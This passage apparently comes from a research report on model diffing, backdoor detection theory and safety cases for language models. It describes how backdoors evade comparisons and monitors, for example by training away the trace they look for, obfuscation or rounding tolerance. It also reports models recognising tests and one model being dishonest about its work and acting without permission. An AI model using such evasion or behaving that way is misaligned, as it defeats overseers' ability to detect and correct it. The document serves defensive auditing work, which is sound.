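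Diffing did little better in the later rounds with language models. Crosscoders gave weak evidence about a model trained to claim that incurable diseases could be cured, and none about a model trained to promote a brand of detergent. The round on medical advice also went wrong because the red team had fine-tuned only one of the two models with LoRA and left the extra modules in place, so the blue team could see at once that the architectures differed. Such a test should give the harmless model the same amount and type of training as the flawed one.

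Separating the teams is a good design because it prevents the people reading the results from unconsciously looking for an answer they already know. But in these rounds the blue team knew that one model in each pair was bad. It could pick the more suspicious model without setting a threshold for suspicion, so the scores give neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. For a safety case, the blue team should receive models one at a time, each with its reference. Some of the models should have only harmless fine-tuning, and the team should not know how many.

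Balappanawar and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to run repeated rounds in which both teams fully adapted their strategies, and they recommend longer contests as future work. Those contests would be the most informative tests against an informed adversary, because a red team that has seen how the blue team caught its last model is much closer to an insider who can practise against the tools.

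### When the comparisons disagree

One simple way to combine the comparisons is to go with the majority result. Suppose three tools each have a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 20%, and one raises an alarm while the other two are clean. If the tools are independent, this pattern has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% for a model with a hidden objective and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% for a harmless one. This lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to 1.3%, which seems reassuring.

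Now suppose that any hidden objective would come from an adversary who knows the two tools that gave clean results and evades each of them 90% of the time, but does not know the third. If there is a hidden objective, the same pattern has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65%, so seeing it raises the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to 21%. Partly successful evasion would produce one alarm among several clean results, so a majority vote is a poor rule against an informed adversary.

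Bloomfield and Littlewood use a stricter rule for their two-legged arguments, in which the claim fails if either leg rejects it. In their example, one leg is a proof that a program has no faults of a certain kind, and the other is testing. If testing finds such a fault, confidence in the proof drops to zero, and only the testing leg remains. Likewise, if an auditor confirms that a model has a backdoor, it doesn't matter how many comparisons came back clean. Each of those comparisons missed the backdoor, so the developer should also put less trust in clean results from the same kinds of comparison on other models.

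Most alarms will be unconfirmed, but how the comparisons disagree can suggest where to look. If the weight comparison ranks a strange word at the top and the ordinary-text comparisons do not, the behaviour may be rare or someone may have trained the trace away. Harmless training on varied data could produce the same pattern. The auditor can search for inputs that bring out the behaviour. If the ordinary-text comparisons find something and the weight comparison doesn't, the weight comparison may be unable to read the change, and the auditor should go back to the simple checks on the weights. If nobody can explain the alarm, the combined result is not clean.

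Treating every alarm this seriously is a burden because each extra tool adds false alarms. If each tool independently raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless models, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one alarm is 36% with two tools, 49% with three and 89% with ten. Littlewood and Wright leave aside the cost of rejecting a safe system, though they note that it may be economically important. A developer running several comparisons has to consider false alarms, because a team that sees one at every other update will probably stop investigating alarms properly.

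The developer could require alarms from at least two of the three tools. If the tools' errors are independent, this lowers the false alarm rate from 49% to 10%, but it raises the joint miss rate from 0.8% to 10%, and an adversary then has to evade only two of the tools. The developer could instead make each tool less sensitive. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 20% with three tools would limit each one to about 7%, so each tool would miss more hidden objectives.

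Extra tools can even weaken a clean result. In the worst case, the three tools all miss the same 20% of hidden objectives but raise false alarms independently. All three then give clean results for 51% of harmless models, whereas a single tool does so for 80%. If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 5%, three clean results lower it to 2.0%, while one clean result from a single tool lowers it to 1.3%. Real tools would seldom be this bad, since some of their random alarms would occur on models that do have a hidden objective.

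In practice, people investigate the alarms and dismiss most of them, and any real alarm they dismiss adds to the miss rate. Suppose the three tools are independent, and the investigators correctly dismiss 95% of false alarms but wrongly dismiss 30% of real ones. The false alarm rate falls from 49% to about 2%, but the miss rate rises from 0.8% to 31%, nearly all of it due to the investigators. Red-team trials should therefore include the investigation, done by the same people under the same time pressure as in a real release.

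## What has been proved about detecting hidden behaviour

Red-team trials show how a comparison performs against the adversaries on that team. A proof can cover every adversary of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but only in a simplified mathematical setting. The main theorems concern backdoors in classifiers, models that give each input one of a few labels. They show that some adversaries can defeat every efficient test, but that a defender can detect or disable other adversaries' backdoors without knowing their methods. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out methods such as trying every possible input.

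### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. This holds for any classifier if the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its labels. If the auditor has the full weights and the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model. One trains only the final weighting of a set of randomly chosen wave functions (random Fourier features), and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units.

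The proof shows that an auditor who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even when able to query both. This severely limits output comparison, because no real developer has a reference as good as the exact model from before the tampering. The guarantee doesn't extend to an auditor who can subtract one model's weights from the other's. It seems safe to infer that subtraction would show that something had changed, though not necessarily what.

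When the auditor has one model's weights and its training data, an independently trained reference model probably wouldn't help either. This too is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because the proof already covers auditors who use the data to train any reasonable number of clean models themselves.

Checking how the model was made is more promising. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever trains the model could prove cryptographically that the training ran as specified and used random numbers the adversary did not control. The proof takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself, and it doesn't protect a customer who relies on the supplier to design the training.

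Neither of the two simple kinds of model resembles a modern language model, but that offers only limited reassurance. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even an auditor with full access can't set off the backdoor without the attacker's secret.

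### A game between an attacker and a defender

Since finding a backdoor in advance can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender only has to judge a single input when it arrives. They describe this as a game about functions that label every input 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
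2. A trigger *t* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *t* and chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. The two functions must disagree on *t*, but they may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and has to decide which case it is.

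A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The attacker has to choose *f* before seeing the trigger, because otherwise it could make the two cases look the same. Suppose every function in the class labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. The attacker could choose an *f* that labels *t* 1 and a *g* that labels some other random input 1. In either case, the defender would almost always receive a function that labels one random input 1, together with an unrelated input labelled 0, and could only guess.

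If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, or one half if that is larger, so the defender can win almost every time only if ε, the share of inputs the backdoor changes, is well below 1/*d*. The defence works by learning a function from the class, and the VC dimension roughly determines how many examples that takes.

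The defender has the suspect function label some random inputs, learns a new function from those labels, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. With about 1/(5ε) random inputs, the chance that the backdoor affects any of them is at most one in five, so the new function usually learns the ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. Activation matching, which trains a copy on harmless prompts, seems to rely on the same principle, although the theorem does not cover it.

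The guarantee is weak for anything as large as a language model. The proof implies that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15*d*ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. If a model with four billion weights had a VC dimension of four billion, this bound would beat guessing only for backdoors that change fewer than one input in 120 billion. A trigger could be that rare if it were a long random string, but not if it were a topic such as classical music. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask separately what an efficient defender can do.

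| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Boolean circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |
| The same circuits, restricted to few layers | Unknown |

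"Moderate size" means a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The "yes" answers hold only if ε is small enough.

Decision trees show why defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree labels an input by following a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf. The defender counts the questions and rejects the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, the limit can be 20, because a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing more. Suppose a backdoor changes the label of at most one input in 2⁴¹ (about two trillion). Singling out so few inputs takes at least 41 questions about the trigger across the original and backdoored trees combined. The original tree almost certainly uses 20 or fewer, so the backdoored tree must use at least 21, and the defender rejects the trigger.

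Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function arrived at its answer without needing to run it on other inputs. Looking inside a neural network has the same appeal. But they also describe a logical formula with a hidden exception, in which no individual part does anything unusual when the exception applies. A defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the exception. The whale backdoor with rewritten parameters, which was unreadable in the weight comparison, shows that something similar can happen in a language model.

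The negative result for circuits concerns deliberate obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. Even if the backdoor changes the label of only one input, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Large neural networks can perform the same computations as these circuits, so presumably no efficient defence works for every network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof, but they find obfuscation in a looser sense much more plausible.

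The defender in this game never receives *f* and *g* together. If it had *f* as a trusted reference, it could reject any input on which the two functions disagreed and win every time, even against obfuscated circuits. This is an inference from the rules, not one of the paper's theorems. However, anyone who had *f* could simply use it and would not need *g*. In practice, the reference is an older model that the developer wants to replace. If the update changed 10% of the answers for harmless reasons, the same rule would reject 10% of ordinary inputs.

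Even so, a reference model may be more useful after deployment than before. Before deployment, the auditor has to find an input on which the models differ, which may be infeasible. Once somebody sends the trigger, the developer can run both models on it.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it notices signs of being in training. They point out that the analogy does not hold for the trigger, because the attacker in the game needs a strategy that works for a random trigger, whereas a model's own hidden objective would depend on its architecture and training data. Defences that learn a new function are also less convincing here, because the worry is that ordinary learning produced the bad behaviour. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and about giving the defender information on how the model was trained. In their circuit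 example, one piece of information from the construction of the backdoored function would make the trigger easy to detect.

### What an adversary can do with poisoned data alone

The adversaries in these negative results control the model or the randomness of its training. The outsider described earlier can only add poisoned data, which Kaneko shows is a disadvantage.

A backdoored model contains a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. In cryptography, the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, and nobody else can work out how. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could use poisoning to install a similar rule, which would let the attacker produce new triggers at will but which no efficient defender could reconstruct.

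A defender can learn any trigger rule that poisoning can install, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If training on poisoned examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and seldom to anything else, the training has learned the rule from those examples, and the defender can run the same training. If the attacker's procedure reliably gives a model that misses at most 5% of triggers and misfires on at most 2% of other inputs, the defender's reconstruction will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Poisoning also can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn, because poisoning is itself an efficient learning method. A secret key makes no difference, since it would have to reach the model through the same examples.

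The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Those examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used.
- The model applies the rule by itself, without consulting an outside system, and the defender has its weights and knows the training procedure.
- The defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including representative triggers.

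The last assumption is the hardest for an auditor to meet. A rule such as "the prompt contains this string of 20 random characters" is easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to guess without them. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to obtain, and limits the claim to reconstructing the rule. The claim doesn't cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor, and a clean result is supposed to show that it has none.

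Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and half of all possible lists were triggers. In one version, the number in a single secret position determined whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on all 16 numbers in a way that is very hard to learn, and both the models and the reconstructions scored about chance (50%). The backdoored models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

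The lists were too short for the hard rule to be cryptographically secure, so this test covers only what ordinary training can learn, not what every efficient method can. With more realistic backdoors, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice, the attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was again close, within two percentage points.

In another experiment, the defender had to find triggers without being given labelled examples. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all *k* secret strings. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking how the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000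 examples.

The theorem does not involve a trusted reference, but one could help at this stage. Comparing the suspect with a reference can suggest words or prompts close to the trigger, as the searches described earlier did for several backdoors. The auditor could test them on both models and use the results as labelled examples. Kaneko did not test this combination.

The theorem may not fully cover poisoned pretraining data either. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor in web-style documents, and it later fired while the model was issuing commands as an agent. The poisoned examples and the inputs that triggered the backdoor came from different distributions, which violates the theorem's first assumption. An outsider probably still can't hide a backdoor cryptographically this way, but the proof doesn't establish that.

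### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study when a defender can make an untrusted model safe without first determining whether it has a backdoor.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The program answers 87 and 85, and the user then asks it to add those, which gives 72, the correct answer. The user never asks the original question, so an error planted there does no harm. Any of the three random-looking questions might still hit an error, but repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

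The same approach works for a model if the correct answers have enough structure. Suppose the correct answers are nearly a linear function of *n* numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input in question, runs the suspect model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct answer for that input. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will seldom affect it. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on *n*.

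The basic method loses accuracy. With 1,000 numbers per input, it guarantees an answer to within one unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. In a refined version, the loss grows slightly more slowly with *n*, and the answers are right on average, so the adversary can't push them consistently in one direction. But it needs some correctly labelled data and assumes that any errors in that data are not malicious. The basic method also extends to polynomials, where the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the degree.

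For some yes-or-no questions about strings of bits, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to produce an entire clean model from a suspect one. The correct answers must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a weighted sum of simple patterns in which no pattern has a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are an example. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain those patterns, even if an adversary built it, so the defender can use the suspect model to find out which patterns matter and then measure their weights afresh from trusted data. The resulting model is almost independent of which accurate model the adversary supplied, so the backdoor does not carry over.

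These methods only need to query the model, so they work even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Unlike the detection game, they let the adversary choose which input to attack, but they assume the adversary can't influence the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a random sample, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure.

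No method of this kind can work for every problem. If the answers to some questions reveal nothing about the answers to others, cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. Language is probably much closer to this case than to the linear one. Prompts are not evenly spread over any simple region, and there is no obvious way to replace a request for medical advice with random requests whose answers determine the right reply. Many prompts also have no single correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and name broader, more realistic families of problems as a goal for future work.

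A trusted reference could supply the methods that need trusted data with correct labels on questions it answers reliably. A developer could also clean a language model more roughly by training the reference to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts and deploying that copy in place of the suspect. Activation matching already produces such a copy. The copy would probably not acquire a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the prompts, but none of these theorems guarantees that. It could miss useful abilities that the prompts didn't call for, and it would learn any objective that shaped the suspect's ordinary answers. Szablewski and colleagues, after all, used imitation to pass quirks from one model to another.

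## Writing the claims that the evidence supports

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should be a clear and checkable argument, ideally for a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A developer who writes "the comparison was clean" gives no bound, and a reviewer can't check the claim without knowing what the comparison could have found. The table lists six claims the developer might make instead, ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

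| Claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The two model files are identical | Matching cryptographic checksums | An insider who swaps a file after the check |
| The change came from this logged training process | Complete records, and an outsider who repeats parts of the training | An insider who controls the records |
| The developer found no accidental change of a tested kind | Comparisons that detect such changes in test models and seldom raise alarms on harmless updates | Anyone who hides a change on purpose |
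| The comparisons would probably have caught an adversary who didn't know about them | Blind trials with a red team that doesn't know the tools | An insider who knows the tools, or poisoned data that also reached the reference |
| Evading the comparisons would cost the adversary something measurable | Trials in which a red team tries to evade them and measures what its backdoor loses | An adversary with a cheaper way to evade them |
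| The model has no hidden objective | A reference known to be clean, and a miss rate close to zero against every adversary | Any adversary in the rows above, or a flaw that both models share |

### What each claim commits the developer to

The claim that the files are identical comes first because one command can verify it. It is not a weak claim, but it applies only when a developer is checking that a model has not been updated.

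The claim about accidental changes covers mistakes in training, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A developer could truthfully write that a tool found no accidental change even if the tool was useless. The claim becomes informative when the developer also states which kinds of change the tool detected in trials, and how often.

To justify "probably" in the claim about an unaware adversary, developers need a probability estimated from trials that resemble the threat. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned a much larger share of their data than some attacks need, so their backdoors are a poor basis for that estimate. For now, developers who want to make this claim have to run their own trials with realistic amounts of poisoned data.

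The claim that evasion is costly is a claim about deterrence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give a formula for arguments of this kind. If an AI system weighs outcomes against each other, it should leave a harmful act alone when

*U*(default) > (1 − *P*) *U*(success) + *P* *U*(caught)

where *P* is the probability of being caught and *U* is how much the system values each outcome. The same reasoning applies to a human insider.

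Suppose that an ordinary backdoor always works, but the comparison catches it 90% of the time. An evasive backdoor works 48% of the time, like one of those that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, and the comparison catches it only 10% of the time. (Both catch rates are invented for illustration.) If the adversary cares only about success, what matters is the chance that the backdoor goes undetected and works, which is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43 for the evasive one. Evasion roughly halves the backdoor's reliability but makes the attack about four times as likely to succeed. The adversary would do better with the ordinary backdoor only if the evasive one worked less than about 11% of the time. A measurable loss of reliability therefore doesn't necessarily deter evasion, and the developer has to report what the adversary gains by evading as well as what it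 loses.

Clymer and colleagues rate incentive arguments as weak to moderate at best, because many rely on assumptions about what an AI system wants. The formula also doesn't cover a training process that drifts towards passing the comparison, because such a process has no preferences and can't be deterred.

No published comparison comes close to supporting the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% probability of catastrophe as an example of an acceptable risk. If a developer applied that figure to hidden objectives and started from a 5% probability that the model has one, a test with a 20% false alarm rate would need a miss rate of about 1.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 200 trials without a miss, and the result would still hold only for adversaries like the red team. For some simple kinds of model, proofs by Goldwasser and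 colleagues rule out any efficient test that works against every adversary.

### Training records

Model diffing is a way to infer what training did from its results. Training records describe what went into training and can support the claim that a particular process produced the change.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied how to check such records in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that a trainer uses to convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The trainer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved periodically during training. The trainer also commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, so it can't try many sets and keep one that suits it.

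The most direct check is to start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating all the training takes as much compute as the original run, so a verifier would normally repeat only a sample. If a run has 100 segments and the trainer falsified 20 of them, a verifier who repeats five at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the falsified segments. If the trainer falsified only one segment, the chance is 5%. A backdoor may need only a short burst of extra training, so random checks are least likely to catch the tampering that matters most to a safety case. The verifier could improve the odds by also repeating any segment in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount.

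Choi and colleagues also propose a check that needs less compute. Models temporarily overfit to recent training data, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the record places just before it. This can expose a trainer who lists data they never used. It is much less useful against a trainer who omits data they did use, because the verifier has no copy of the missing examples to test.

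Repeated training seldom gives exactly the same weights, because different chips round numbers differently. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, and an adversary might fit a malicious change inside that tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh address this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by having the trainer record how it rounded borderline numbers, so that a verifier with different chips can reproduce the run exactly. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

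Even a perfect training record shows only that the listed data produced the model, not that the data was safe. If an outsider slips 250 poisoned web pages into the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the developer's records will list those pages and still be complete and accurate. The records would also be complete and accurate if badly designed rewards gave the model an unwanted goal.

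Reinforcement learning makes record-keeping harder because the model produces much of the training material. The model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The developer has to keep the tasks, the attempts, the scores and the version of each grader to reconstruct the process.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes guidelines for this stage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include reviewing training data both automatically and by hand, and keeping transcripts of the model's actions in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports another guideline, that a developer should be able to easily trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating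 data or grading answers. A developer that discovers a flaw in a model that has already helped train others would need this record to know which of its reference models to stop trusting.

Outside experts are also starting to examine records of this kind. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. They will therefore examine what the training rewarded, which a verifier who only repeats the computation would not do.

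Readers of Apollo's reports may not see all of its evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Records and comparisons are more useful together than separately. If "whale" tops the word list and the records contain a large set of documents about marine life, the auditor has a likely explanation and can check it. The finding is much more serious if nothing in the records concerns whales. If an insider trained an evasive model elsewhere and substituted it for a checkpoint, the word lists might show nothing suspicious, but repeating that segment of training would produce a different model.

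### Keeping a comparison informative

A comparison that worked in trials can stop working once people rely on it, because the people and processes that shape models adapt to it. Several precautions can slow this adaptation, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A developer can withhold the text on which the models will be compared. An adversary who knows the exact passages could train the suspect model to behave like the reference only on those passages. But secrecy helps little if the adversary can guess what kind of text will be used. In a test by Haselhorst and colleagues, the adversary didn't know the auditor's prompts but still made its backdoor harder to find, especially when it trained on a broad set of its own prompts. A developer should therefore vary the kind of text as well as the sample, perhaps by adding text in other languages or records of agents at work.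 Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends giving regulators the details of defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a public account could serve as a guide for insiders. The withheld text and the exact alarm rule could go in the same annex, so that reviewers could examine them without the developer publishing them.

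Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated Diff Mining by training against the trace it looks for, which strengthens the case for never training on the results of a comparison. OpenAI's guidelines contain a similar rule for written reasoning. According to The Indian Express, the rule is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people or programs that monitor it. A developer could apply the same rule to model diffing by keeping the results away from every grader and every automated process that selects training data.

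Such a rule doesn't stop people from acting on the results. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is sensible, since it is better to find a problem early than at release. But if researchers adjust the training until a tool stops reporting problems, a clean result from that tool is weak evidence. A developer could use some comparisons for debugging and reserve at least one for the safety case. The reserved comparison should differ in kind from the others, because evasion of one method on ordinary text carried over to another.

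When a developer compares many checkpoints instead of only the finished model, less harmless change accumulates between neighbouring checkpoints, and the developer can see roughly when a suspicious change appeared and look up what the model was learning at the time. These comparisons may also catch a behaviour before the model has learned to hide it, since activation matching could detect even a half-learned backdoor. However, they can miss the slow drift described earlier, which comparisons with a distant reference can partly address, and they produce more false alarms.

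Finally, the developer can run its red-team trials before anyone reads the result for the real model. If it sees that result first, it may be tempted to pick a threshold the model passes, or to explain away a strange word it would have counted as an alarm in a trial. Medical researchers register their analyses before a trial for much the same reason. So that others can verify the order, the developer could deposit the alarm rule and the trial results with an outside party, who would then release the comparison of the real model.

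Clymer and colleagues describe a suitable trial, which they call a testbed. Evaluators train one model that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another that is consistently benign. In their example, the misbehaving model writes malware when it could use the malware to escape and the researchers wouldn't detect it. The developer then has to work out which model is which, using only inputs on which the two behave the same. Clymer and colleagues consider testbeds practical to build now and applicable even to very powerful systems, but they rate the maximum strength of testbeds as only moderate because the analogy between the planted flaw and the real one may not hold.

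They also recommend that a third party write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Even if the risk case is the wrong format, someone other than the developer should be assigned to explain how the model could have passed the comparison and still be dangerous.

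### How safety-case authors rate this kind of evidence

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments on three scales. Practicality measures how soon a developer could make the argument. Scalability measures how capable a system it could cover, and a strong rating means it would still work for systems whose output humans can't reliably evaluate. Maximum strength measures how much confidence the argument could give. A weak argument can only supplement others, a moderate one can, combined with others, bring the risk to an acceptable level, and a strong one could do so alone.

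| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability shows that the model isn't reasoning about evading controls | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability shows that the model isn't faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model can't reason about misbehaving without writing it down | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
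| The developer passes testbeds | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| A formal proof shows that the model is safe | Weak | Strong | Strong |

A clean diff fits best in the second row. The high rating for interpretability in the first row describes what it could do in principle. Clymer and colleagues thought the tools of early 2024 gave only a "hazy understanding" of what a model was thinking. Their main objection was that a tool's resolution might be too low to detect the dangerous reasoning. They also suggest checking whether the model knows that its developer uses interpretability methods on it, an early form of the question about informed adversaries.

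The tools have improved since then, but the objection about resolution still applies, and the evasive models Petrowitsch and colleagues built are concrete examples of it. On Clymer and colleagues' scale, a clean result now seems to be at best moderate evidence against accidental changes, and weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

Google DeepMind avoided the problem in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by arguing that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm covertly. Clymer and colleagues consider such arguments strong but expect them to stop working as models become more capable, so developers will eventually need evidence about the models' goals.

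Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object more to how Clymer and colleagues would use safety arguments than to how they rate them. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning parts of a safety case into fixed standards where possible. Feakins and colleagues reply that fixed standards are rigid, whereas a safety case should change throughout a system's life. A fixed standard would cause another problem for model diffing, because if regulators announced that a model passes when no suspicious word appears in the top ten, an adversary would know exactly how well it had to hide.

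Feakins and colleagues discuss the objection from AI safety researcher Greenblatt that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They answer that making a good safety case includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would presumably prefer a record of comparisons from the whole training run to a single clean result at the end.

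### What developers do in practice

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists four kinds of evidence that developers should report about a model's motives: interpretability results, cases of cheating during training, logs of observed misbehaviour, and results from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, describes using model diffing to compare the model at earlier and later points in training on material from alignment tests. Some of the features that strengthened most represented fake or suspicious content, a sign that the model was getting better at recognising tests. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. The comparison therefore gave a reason to place less trust in the model's good behaviour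 on other tests. Current tools are better used to find problems like this than to certify that nothing is wrong, because researchers can follow up a positive finding with an experiment.

OpenAI's published methods mostly concern behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines the September guidelines, whose measures include backtesting, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, worst-case stress tests and written dissents. The outline does not mention comparing weights or activations. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In thezvi's opinion, even following every guideline would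 not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Comparison with an earlier model has already helped to stop a release, though the comparison was of test results. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. The new model was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ordinary testing revealed these faults, so the case provides little evidence about hidden objectives, but it shows that a developer will act when a relative claim turns out to be false.

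OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, so a comparison between GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement would not reveal any flaw that both inherited from that base. The safety case for the replacement should also mention the rejected candidate.

### A sample claim

Suppose a developer has compared version 4 of a model with version 3. The figures below are invented, but a large company could run trials of this size.

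| | Supportable version | Overclaiming version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The comparisons found no sign that training since version 3 gave version 4 a triggered behaviour. At 95% confidence, they would have caught at least 90% of behaviours like those in the trials, if planted by someone who didn't know about the comparisons. | Model diffing confirmed that version 4 has no hidden objective. |
| Evidence | In 60 blind trials, the auditors flagged all 30 models with planted behaviours and 3 of 30 harmless updates. The same auditors then found nothing in version 4, using the same rule. An outside team repeated parts of the logged training and got matching checkpoints. | Three independent comparisons came back clean. |
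| Assumptions | Version 3 has no such behaviour. Real hidden behaviours would resemble those in the trials. Nobody trained or selected version 4 using the results. The model in use has the same fingerprint as the one compared. | None given. |
| Strongest objection | An insider who knew about the comparisons could have trained the trace away, possibly without weakening the behaviour. | None given. |

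The overclaiming version may be based on the same work, but it turns a relative claim into an absolute one and extends a result about one kind of adversary to all adversaries. The word "independent" is also unjustified unless the developer has measured how often the three comparisons miss the same model. A reader could not tell from this version what finding would prove the developer wrong.

A reviewer can use the supportable version to update the odds that the model has such a behaviour. Three false alarms in 30 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 24%. With that limit and the 10% limit on the miss rate, the clean result divides the reviewer's odds by about eight, whatever they were at the start.

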